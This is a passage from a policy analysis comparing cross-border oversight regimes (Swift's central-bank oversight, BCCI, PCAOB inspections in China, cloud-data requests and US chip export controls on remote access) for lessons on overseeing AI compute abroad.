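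- **Communication with users:** it should tell users enough for them to manage their own risks.

These expectations describe results and leave Swift to choose the methods. In 2023, for example, the Oversight Group decided to examine the risks from Swift's own suppliers. The overseers read Swift's policies, and then staff from several central banks spent a week interviewing people from different departments.

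Swift says the central banks that oversee it rely mainly on moral suasion. It gives them board papers, security audits and incident reports, and helps them find other relevant internal documents. The central banks then make recommendations. If Swift disagreed, they could argue, go to its board or ask again, but they could not fine it under this arrangement.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often Swift has followed the recommendations, because the discussions are confidential and the National Bank of Belgium publishes only a selection of the topics. Still, the overseers have impressive access to information, and few of the voluntary programmes in the chemical industry had nearly as much. Providing it is also a relatively small burden for Swift. The overseers mostly want to know how Swift runs its own systems, which its owners also want to know, and the agreements oblige the central banks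 to keep the answers confidential. A bank that dislikes the oversight also cannot easily move its messages to a rival network of the same size.

### The US Treasury's subpoenas

In June 2006 American newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been collecting data on Swift messages since shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to trace terrorists' money. Swift then kept a full copy of its messages at each of its two centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. The Virginia copy brought payments between, say, a French and an Italian bank within reach of American law. The Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands that need no judge's approval. Swift complied after negotiating limits on how officials could search the data.

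Journalists asked what the overseers had been doing. The National Bank of Belgium answered in a one-page statement, *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006). It said that the group monitored Swift only where financial stability was at stake, that the group considered the subpoenas to be outside that remit, and that it had no authority "either to approve or prohibit" Swift's compliance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, later established that the overseers had known about the transfers since 2002.

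The statement was accurate, and it shows how narrow the arrangement was. The central banks had agreed to oversee Swift because they all wanted payments to work. They had no common position on whether the United States should read European payment data, and were unlikely to reach one with the Federal Reserve in the group.

The position eventually changed because Swift changed where it kept its data. Belgium's privacy commission concluded in September 2006 that the transfers had broken Belgian data protection law, although it closed the case in Swift's favour two years later. Swift built a new centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia. American subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so the United States had to negotiate with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A second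 took effect that August. Under it, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before Swift hands over data.

Governments have also used law when they wanted Swift to cut off customers. The EU passed binding rules that made it disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022. *Verslag van de eerste lezing*, a parliamentary committee report (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025), records that in January 2025 a Belgian MP, Vincent Van Quickenborne, recalled that Swift had refused a request for information about transactions from Russian bodies during the war in Ukraine. He gave few details. Still, these episodes suggest that Swift's openness about its own systems did not extend to its customers' affairs.

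### The Bangladesh theft

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers that Bangladesh's central bank used to reach the Swift network. They sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York false instructions to pay out about $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. The New York Fed rejected most of the instructions but paid out $81 million (Fortune, *Banks Need Tighter SWIFT Security, Central Banks Warn*, 2016).

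The thieves succeeded without breaching Swift's core network because Swift delivered any message sent from a customer's terminal with the right credentials. The overseers had concentrated on risks under Swift's own control, which largely excluded security at its roughly 11,000 customers. The oversight may have worked as its designers intended and still missed the easiest way to attack the system.

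The overseers wrote to bank regulators, who had ordinary legal powers over banks, and urged them to examine how banks protected their connections to Swift. They also closely monitored Swift as it set up its Customer Security Programme. Under this programme, Swift publishes a list of compulsory and advisory security controls, and every customer must report whether it meets them. Swift later required independent assessments as well. The overseers help revise the list each year, and the 2024 revision made one advisory control compulsory.

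Swift has told the overseers that incidents at its customers have become rarer. As of the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report, no customer had reported an incident involving a fraudulent message over the network since the start of 2021. This is a good result, but the figures come from Swift and depend on customers reporting their own failures. Banks were also improving their security for other reasons in those years, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement.

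Swift built a tool that lets bank supervisors see what the banks in their country have reported about their own security, but the National Bank of Belgium found that supervisors were using the data less than the overseers had expected. In some countries several authorities share responsibility for banks, and it was hard to work out which of them should have access.

The response to the theft is the best evidence that moral suasion can lead to real changes in security. But central banks had to persuade only one firm, Swift, which could then impose controls on thousands of banks through its terms of service because those banks could hardly do without it. Cloud companies have less power over AI developers, who can switch providers.

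### Why the overseers wanted a legal backstop

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the oversight of Swift as part of a review of Belgium's financial system. In *Belgium Encouraged to Continue Strengthening Oversight of Critical Payments Node* (2018), the IMF advised the National Bank of Belgium to consider additional regulatory and supervisory powers. It also recommended that the Swift Oversight Forum admit more countries, from different regions and at different stages of development. The National Bank of Belgium had already invited several more by the time the IMF published this advice.

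The overseers themselves later came to support a law. They planned to write parts of the existing framework into Belgian legislation as a legal backstop, with formal powers held in reserve in case cooperation failed. The framework had last had a major review in 2005, and regulators had since imposed much stricter rules on banks' computer systems, including an EU regulation on digital resilience. Those rules did not apply directly to Swift, so a bank could face binding requirements for its own systems while the network it depended on faced only non-binding expectations.

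Swift had also begun to use more off-the-shelf technology and to offer more services in competition with other firms, as Vincent Versluys explains in an overview of the National Bank of Belgium's work by Goret, de Guzman and several colleagues (2025). He points to the political climate too. The competition seems especially important because a cooperative that only runs a shared network has much the same interests as its overseers, while one trying to win business may be less willing to spend money on safeguards or discuss its plans.

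In the memorandum attached to the Belgian bill on the oversight of providers of financial messaging services (*Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*), Van den Heuvel (2024) writes that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some market infrastructures and could not always secure compliance. His example is the European Central Bank's 2014 decision to make its expectations of large payment systems legally binding. He does not accuse Swift of refusing anything.

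Members of the parliamentary committee noticed this, and one of them, Lode Vereeck, asked what the problem at Swift was. Swift's general counsel, Nathan Van De Velde, told the committee that the existing oversight was effective and that the bill was not a reaction to recent events, though he thought a formal framework made sense. Van den Heuvel said the law would improve the flow of information and give the central bank a legal basis for requesting any data it considered relevant. This might mean that Swift had sometimes been slow to supply documents, but he gave no example, and Swift's managers had helped to prepare the bill.

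There is no good evidence that moral suasion had stopped working. After more than 25 years with a cooperative firm, the overseers still did not want to depend on its cooperation indefinitely. They were also in no great hurry, since the bill reached parliament more than six years after the IMF's advice.

### What the Belgian law adds, and how much of it is in force

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed the law in plenary on 24 April 2025 (*Wetsontwerp houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, 2025). The plenary made no changes to the committee's version, which contains the detailed provisions (*Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

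Some of its provisions cover every financial messaging company established in Belgium. The National Bank of Belgium can demand any information it considers necessary, inspect premises, copy documents and question staff. These powers have applied to Swift since 1 January 2026. They are narrower for information about individual people, which would limit any attempt to use them to look through payments.

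The heavier duties and penalties apply only to a "systemically important" provider. A company qualifies if it has averaged at least a billion messages a year over three years, and Swift handles about twelve times that many. But Swift gains that status only when the National Bank of Belgium formally notifies it. Versluys expected this during 2026, after which the rest of the law would apply. The information powers are already in force, but Swift can be fined only if the notification has gone ahead.

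The penalties for a designated provider increase in steps:

1. The central bank sets a deadline for correcting a fault.
2. If Swift misses the deadline, the bank can require more reports, restrict payments to shareholders or charge up to €50,000 a day, a penalty that reaches its ceiling of €2.5 million after 50 days.
3. If the fault continues, the bank can appoint a special commissioner whose written consent Swift's managers would need, replace the managers or suspend the business.

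Urgent or very serious cases can go straight to the last step. Separately, the bank can fine Swift up to 10% of its annual net turnover for breaking the law, or more if Swift profited from the breach.

The National Bank of Belgium seems very unlikely to suspend a network that the world's banks use every day. The smaller powers are more credible, and the most useful may be the right to see documents, because overseers can use it without disrupting payments.

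The law gives foreign central banks no powers of their own. The National Bank of Belgium may make non-binding cooperation arrangements with them, and it must consult the participants before it issues new rules or guidance under the law. It may also share confidential information with them on certain conditions. If the Bank of Canada wanted to force Swift to hand over a document, it would still have to persuade the Belgian authorities to act.

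### BCCI, a bank with no lead overseer

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972, and it grew to have offices in about 70 countries. Its holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and the group's managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so no single firm examined all the accounts.

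Luxembourg's regulator was responsible for the parent company, but the group did almost all of its business in other countries. The Bank of England supervised the British branches, which were a large part of the group, and did not want responsibility for the rest. In the late 1980s several regulators therefore formed a college, which met informally to compare what they knew. Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland were the first members, and Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands, France and the United Arab Emirates joined later.

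The college had no legal powers, and none of its members took charge of the BCCI group as a whole. It relied on what BCCI and its auditors chose to report, and BCCI's managers were using fictitious loans and unrecorded deposits to hide enormous losses. Meetings between regulators could do little about this because each had received false accounts.

The Bank of England finally uncovered the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) by using a formal power. In March 1991 it commissioned a report under the Banking Act 1987 from Price Waterhouse, by then the group's sole auditor. The firm reported in June, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed BCCI together.

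Lord Justice Bingham investigated the affair for the British government and published his *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* in October 1992. He criticised the Bank of England for relying too heavily on other regulators and for not using its existing powers to follow up warnings. He did not consider the college an adequate substitute for one authority supervising the whole group. He also recommended giving the Bank of England an explicit power to refuse or withdraw a licence if a group's structure made it impossible to supervise properly.

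The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, had already responded in July 1992. It set four minimum standards for international banks:

1. A capable home-country authority should supervise the whole group, on the basis of its combined accounts.
2. A bank should have the consent of both its home and host supervisors before it opens an office abroad.
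3. Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it may restrict the bank's activities or refuse it entry.

The Basel Committee cannot make law, so its standards were not binding. But the Committee asked each country to use its licensing laws against any bank that nobody supervised properly. A bank that wanted a branch in New York or London now had reason to make sure that its home supervisor was adequate. The United States had already taken a similar step in December 1991, when a statute made it much harder for foreign banks to open offices there without proper supervision at home.

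### What made the difference

| | Swift | BCCI |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness of the firm | Shares board papers and audits with its overseers | Managers deceived regulators and auditors |
| Lead overseer | National Bank of Belgium since the 1990s | None for the whole group |
| Home-state law | No specific law until 2026, but Belgium could pass one | Luxembourg supervised the parent, but almost all the business was abroad |
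| Result | Oversight continues, now with legal powers | Regulators closed the bank in 1991 |

Swift had the advantage on every row, so we cannot tell from these two cases which factor matters most. The most obvious candidate is willingness to cooperate. Swift's owners are banks that want a safe network, whereas BCCI would have gone out of business if it had answered honestly. Compute providers' willingness would also depend on what their records contain.

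A lead overseer helps even when a firm is honest, because the firm has to explain itself only once and someone is responsible for noticing gaps. BCCI was dishonest, but a lead overseer would at least have had the authority to ask for all of its accounts together. It might still have missed the fraud, since Price Waterhouse had been auditing the whole group since 1987 and did not set out the full extent of the fraud until 1991.

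Britain had legal powers over BCCI for years before anyone used them. Swift was also within legal reach, even though central banks oversaw it informally. Its headquarters, managers and legal identity were Belgian, and Belgium's parliament could have legislated at any time. Most of the overseers had no such power behind them, but the National Bank of Belgium, which spoke for them, came from the one country that did. Swift had good reason to satisfy the bank long before the 2025 law, if only because a refusal might have brought that law sooner.

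Swift's history is therefore good evidence that foreign authorities can share in oversight when the firm's home state takes the lead. It is much weaker evidence of what they could achieve if the home state were hostile or uninterested. In the Johor example from earlier, Singapore would have to lead oversight of the company that owns the chips, as Belgium does for Swift, and the sixth government would need an invitation to take part. Membership of the Swift Oversight Forum depends partly on a country's share of Swift's traffic, which favours large economies, and the members that Swift lists do not include Bangladesh, whose central bank lost the $81 million.

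## How did audit inspectors and police fare when they needed consent abroad?

US audit inspectors spent over a decade asking China to let them examine accounting firms there and got almost nothing. Police in Europe and elsewhere got a fair amount of the customer records they asked American cloud companies to hand over voluntarily. In both cases, legislators decided that consent was not enough. They had more cause for complaint than Belgium's parliament, which gave the central bank legal powers over Swift although nobody could point to a serious refusal.

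### A duty to inspect firms abroad

A company whose shares trade in the United States must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. The auditor keeps work papers, a record of what it examined and the evidence it found. In 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the work papers and question the people who did the work.

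According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), any firm that audits a US-listed company, whether foreign or American, must register with the PCAOB and can lose its registration if it withholds documents. The PCAOB must inspect firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Many foreign firms asked for an exemption when the system began in 2003, but the board refused.

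The United States could therefore make rules for an auditor in Shanghai, but its inspectors could not enter the auditor's office without China's consent. Most other governments consented to inspections. The PCAOB began inspecting abroad in 2005 and had reached 33 jurisdictions by the end of 2009, but it still had no access to mainland China, Switzerland or much of the European Union, and could not inspect Hong Kong firms' work on companies' mainland operations.

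The board negotiated with each country's audit regulator. It often inspected jointly with these regulators and could rely partly on their work, but it insisted on choosing which audits to examine and seeing all the relevant papers. In 2010 it began to publish the names of listed companies whose auditors it could not inspect. Switzerland and the EU countries gradually allowed inspections, and by September 2021 the board could inspect everywhere it needed to except mainland China and Hong Kong.

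Persuasion seems to have worked well in Europe, where governments had audit regulators with similar aims. But the PCAOB never relied on persuasion alone, because a firm that lost its registration could no longer audit US-listed companies.

### China's refusal and the 2013 memorandum

China objected that work papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to gather evidence on its territory. It wrote this position into Article 177 of its Securities Law, which took effect in March 2020. The article bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China and bars anyone there from giving them documents about securities business without official approval. An auditor in Shanghai might therefore have to break Chinese law to obey American law.

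In May 2013 the PCAOB and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing audit documents for investigations. It did not cover routine inspections, which the PCAOB hoped to negotiate next. China's securities regulator could also refuse to share documents if it judged that they contained "sensitive information", according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*. According to a note later added to the announcement by the PCAOB (2013), Chinese cooperation since the signing had not been sufficient to obtain documents and testimony in time.

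The American authorities had penalties available but used them cautiously. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding work papers. A judge ordered a six-month ban for four of them in 2014, but the SEC settled the next year for $500,000 each, and the ban never took effect. In 2016 and 2017 the PCAOB sanctioned two Hong Kong firms and several accountants for refusing to cooperate with investigations because of China's position. Banning the largest firms would have been much more disruptive, because it would have left many listed companies without an auditor.

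By 2020 the negotiations had gone on and off for over 13 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump Administration Seeks to Delist U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies for Blocking Audit Inspections* (2020). China made another offer that April. CSIS's *Chinese Company Listings on U.S. Exchanges* (2020) reports that the PCAOB objected that the offer would let China's regulator veto the choice of audits and did not commit to routine inspections. That spring, a fraud at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, drew attention to what American investors could not check.

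The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (2020), in its *Report on Protecting United States Investors*, counted 195 public companies whose audit reports came from PCAOB-registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Those companies were worth about $1.7 trillion in total, including shares traded outside the United States.

### The threat of delisting

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The Act required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority was preventing it from completely inspecting or investigating audit firms. If so, the SEC had to identify the listed companies that used those firms. Once a company had been identified for three consecutive years, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares on US markets. The first year that counted was 2021, so a ban could begin in 2024.

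In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that China was obstructing it in both the mainland and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities insisted that access required a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing such agreements or fully carrying them out.

Cooperation improved within months. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and China's securities regulator began helping it obtain documents in April. In August the two sides signed a Statement of Protocol, which promised the inspectors everything they had been asking for. The PCAOB then spent nine weeks testing whether China would honour it, as described in PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). It set three conditions for complete access:

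- **Selection:** the board alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- **Documents:** inspectors would see complete work papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed.
- **People:** they could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 staff went to Hong Kong and inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, including some of a type that China had previously treated as too sensitive, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed relevant new information on the first day of fieldwork.

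The PCAOB reported that it received everything it asked for on time, and in December 2022 it withdrew its finding of obstruction. It published the inspection reports in May 2023. In all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions on the accounts. This does not mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often choose risky audits, and the board said the findings resembled those from first inspections elsewhere. But the faults were serious, and nobody outside China had been able to look for them before.

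The PCAOB then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. The two largest fines went to PwC firms whose staff had cheated on internal training tests.

Access has apparently continued, since the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determinations in effect. The board must reconsider at least once a year whether it has access, and in December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The lack of new determinations means only that the board has not formally found obstruction, which is less informative than its detailed account of its first inspections.

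### Was it the threat or the negotiation?

PCAOB chair Erica Williams said access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). The timing supports her claim, though she had reason to flatter Congress. More than 13 years of talks and one signed memorandum had produced no full inspection, but the PCAOB obtained one within two years of the Act.

The Act probably mattered because it made the penalty harder to avoid. American regulators could already ban Chinese auditors, but they had always preferred to keep talking, and China may have expected them to continue. Under the new law, the PCAOB still had to judge whether it had complete access, but if it found that it didn't for three years running, the SEC had to ban trading. The ban would also hurt Chinese companies that wanted American investors, giving them a reason to press their own government for a settlement.

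China's securities regulator described the result differently, welcoming the PCAOB's decision and saying it looked forward to "long-term and sustainable cooperation arrangements", according to China Briefing's *US Audit Breakthrough May Prevent Chinese Company Delistings*. There is some truth in this account, because a threat could not settle how inspectors would handle Chinese secrets or where they would work. Negotiators had to find terms China could accept, such as holding the inspections in Hong Kong and having China's own regulator arrange for witnesses to appear. The long talks may have made it easier to agree on these details quickly.

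The threat also depended on companies wanting to stay on US exchanges. In August 2022 five of China's largest state-owned companies announced that they would leave, as Accounting Today reported. They may have had commercial reasons, but leaving would also prevent American inspectors from examining their future audits. If enough Chinese companies had been willing to do the same, the Act would have reduced investors' exposure without giving the PCAOB any access.

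The most plausible explanation is that the threat of a trading ban persuaded China to agree and the negotiation determined how access would work. But China still has to allow each visit, so the inspectors' access depends on China continuing to think that a ban would be worse than inspections. In remarks published by CCH, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said that China had kept its promises "at least in 2022".

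### Asking a cloud company for a customer's records

The police had a different problem, because many of the companies they approached were willing to help. An officer in Lyon trying to find out who opened an email account may need to ask a company in California. Several companies that receive these requests, including Microsoft and Google, also rent out AI compute.

How police fared depended on the type of data they wanted. Subscriber data identifies the customer, for example by name, address and payment details. Traffic data shows when someone sent a message, to whom and from which internet address. Content is the message itself. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids American providers to give content to foreign governments, but it lets them disclose the other two types voluntarily. Foreign police therefore began sending requests directly to the companies.

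To get content, police had to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement under which one state gathers evidence for another. The officer's request went through the French justice ministry to the US Department of Justice, then to an American prosecutor, who asked a judge for a warrant. The provider gave the data to the American authorities, who sent it to France. An expert group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. By then the provider might have deleted the data, a risk that Mondaq's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) gives as one reason for the EU's new rules.

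Under the treaty route, a judge could at least reject a weak request. With voluntary disclosure, the company's staff had to decide whether a foreign police force had a proper reason to ask.

### How often companies answered

A Council of Europe working group on cybercrime counted more than 100,000 requests that governments other than the United States sent directly to Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo in 2014. The companies disclosed at least some data in about 60% of cases. That is a high rate given that they could have ignored every request, and far more cooperation than the PCAOB got from China in the same period.

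Disclosure rates varied widely around the average, both by company and by country. Twitter disclosed much less than Microsoft. In the second half of 2012, Google produced data for 88% of requests from US authorities, about 70% of British requests and fewer than half of French and German ones, according to its transparency report. US authorities did better partly because they could compel disclosure, but they also knew American procedures better and could demand content. The gap between Britain and Germany is harder to explain. Companies set their own policies for each country and could change them without asking anyone.

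Providers had good reason not to answer some of the requests. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, run a project called SIRIUS that helps investigators obtain data from foreign providers. Its annual reports on electronic evidence repeatedly describe similar problems. Investigators write to the wrong company within a corporate group, give an account name that does not exist, cite no valid legal basis or ask for too much. Others ask providers directly for content that requires a treaty request. SIRIUS provides training and standard forms, which can fix many of these mistakes but cannot help when a company understands a valid request and declines it.

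Answering police requests was usually in the companies' interest, because they had users and sales in the countries making them. They also rarely lost an important customer by naming the owner of one account in a fraud case, whereas a compute provider might lose one by naming the developer behind a large training run.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

American police also had trouble getting data that American companies stored abroad. In December 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company found were stored in Dublin. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails. It argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland and that the government should use its treaty with Ireland instead.

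The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so no American official would need to enter Ireland. A federal judge agreed with the government in 2014, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016, reasoning that the 1986 law protected privacy where the data was stored and that Congress had not said the law should apply abroad. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a treaty request quickly, but the US government never made one.

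The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question in March by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government obtained a new warrant, and the court dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft, Google and Apple had all supported the Act, possibly because a company caught between two governments prefers a clear duty to a choice that will anger one of them.

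The Act also made it easier for some foreign governments to get data, by letting the United States sign agreements with countries whose laws adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Police in those countries can then send their own orders for content directly to American providers, without a treaty request. The agreements remove the American ban on answering such orders, but any duty to answer comes from the foreign country's law. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. In the British agreement's first two years, according to the US Department of Justice, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 requests, mostly to intercept communications, while American authorities sent British providers 63.

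Few countries have such an agreement. The US government decides which countries qualify, so a country without an agreement still depends on the treaty or the company's goodwill.

### The European Union's binding orders

The European Commission proposed its own law in April 2018, a few weeks after the CLOUD Act. It objected that voluntary cooperation worked with only a limited number of providers, that each applied different policies, and that nobody could hold them to account for their decisions. Police could not plan an investigation around an answer that might not come, and the treaty route was too slow to be an adequate fallback. Suspects could not be sure that their rights had been protected.

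The resulting e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. An authority in one EU country can now send a binding order to a provider's office or representative in another. Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) explains that a provider must normally produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure. An authority can also order a provider to preserve data, generally for an initial 60 days.

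The regulation covers many cloud and hosting companies, even if they have no office or servers in Europe. To be covered, a company must offer services in the EU and have a substantial connection with it, such as a large number of users there. A company outside the EU that meets this test must appoint a representative in a participating member state and give that representative the means to comply. Both are liable for failures, so the EU in effect has someone within its reach to hold responsible.

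Ireland will probably receive many of these orders, since large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) calls the amount of relevant data held in the country vast. If a provider in Dublin ignores a French order, French police still cannot raid its office. They must ask the Irish authorities to enforce the order, though Irish law now requires those authorities to do so unless a specified exception applies.

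A provider can object that an order is incomplete or conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU. It generally has no separate right to challenge the order, according to Loksa (2026) in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*, and penalties can reach 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Conflicts with foreign law may matter a great deal for American providers because the Stored Communications Act still bars them from giving content to a foreign government unless an exception applies, such as a CLOUD Act agreement. European police may therefore find it easier to compel subscriber data than the messages they often want most.

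It is too early to say how much the regulation will raise the share of requests that succeed. Better forms and a fixed recipient should prevent some of the errors that SIRIUS reported. But a ten-day limit could lead to hasty disclosures, because a provider's staff may have little time to examine each order.

### What a regulator has to know before it can ask

Audit inspectors knew which companies' audits they could not inspect, because every US-listed company files an audit report that names its auditor. The PCAOB could therefore list the affected companies while China was still refusing access. Police also usually start with a specific lead, such as an email address, a telephone number or a payment.

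A regulator responsible for AI compute may not know that a training run exists, since no public register lists training runs and a developer that wants secrecy will not announce its plans. The regulator would have to ask a provider whether any customer was training a very large model, which would require the provider to search all its accounts. Cloud companies often refuse police requests for being too broad, and this request would be broader than most. The regulator also could not tell whether a reply of "none" was true.

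The e-Evidence Regulation does not solve this problem, because it serves criminal investigations and an order must be necessary and proportionate to a particular case, as Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence Regulation* explains. A regulator that only wants to know who is training large models has no crime to investigate. It could report a suspicion to the police, but only after learning about the training run some other way.

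Delay also matters more in overseeing compute than in inspecting audits. Auditors of US-listed companies must keep their work papers for seven years, so an inspector who arrives late can still read them. A frontier training run can finish in a few months, so if a treaty request took ten months, the answer would come long after the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere. The provider's bills could still help an investigator establish who trained the model, but it would be too late to stop the training.

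Inspectors and police also had a way to check some of what they received. The PCAOB could compare work papers with the published accounts and question the auditors separately. A detective can compare an email provider's answer with bank records or a seized phone. If a compute provider reports that a customer used 2,000 chips for a month, a foreign regulator with no access to the data centre, the chip supplier or the customer has little to compare that with. It would need a reliable count of the chips in the data centre to notice that the provider had left some out.

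## How far do US chip controls reach into data centres abroad?

US chip controls cover nearly every data centre that runs advanced American-designed chips, in any country, but until November 2026 they did not clearly cover renting those chips out over a network. The United States then published a rule requiring a licence before a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The US government can enforce this rule partly through the companies that supply the chips, which most other governments cannot do.

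### How a legal condition follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its regulations still apply after a chip has left the United States. They cover "re-exports" from one foreign country to another and "transfers" to a new user or use within the same country. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought Nvidia chips may therefore need a BIS licence to sell them to a Chinese firm in Malaysia.

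Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so many of them never enter the United States. BIS covers these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips.

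BIS began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to supply them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, though the subsidiary could apparently still rent them.

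### Why renting fell outside the rules

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a passage WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stay with the provider, and the customer receives the results.

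Under that reasoning, Chinese developers could lawfully use chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips may have been smuggled onwards, but data centres could also serve Chinese customers without any smuggling.

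BIS wrote in October 2023 that it was "concerned regarding the potential for China to use IaaS solutions" to undermine its controls, and that it was still considering how to respond. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing hardware over a network. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* treats the remark as an admission that the controls did not yet cover rentals.

### Earlier attempts to cover rented chips

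In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and report any that trained a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold their services would have faced similar requirements. The proposal did not cover foreign providers with their own chips, such as the Singapore company in the Johor example. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

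In its last week, the Biden administration had published a much broader measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips many of them could receive. It also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. According to Mondaq, BIS would presume that certain cloud services led to an unlicensed export of such weights. A provider that rented chips to a Chinese developer could therefore have broken the rule without moving any chips.

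Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced a few days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. American technology companies and several allied governments had objected to it. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of prohibited military-intelligence or weapons work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List, a US blacklist of companies that others need a licence to supply. But a data centre that rented chips to a Chinese retailer or chatbot company still appeared to need no licence.

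In January 2026 the administration relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials review licence applications case by case for chips up to a certain performance level, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, exporters had to give BIS lists of the intended remote users, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. This requirement applied only to chips sold under these licences, so it did not cover chips already in Malaysia or Japan.

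In the same month, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The bill would have let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to American chips through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule.

### What triggers a licence under the November rule

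BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue it.

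A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give restricted companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, which is the main target, as well as Iran, North Korea and Russia.

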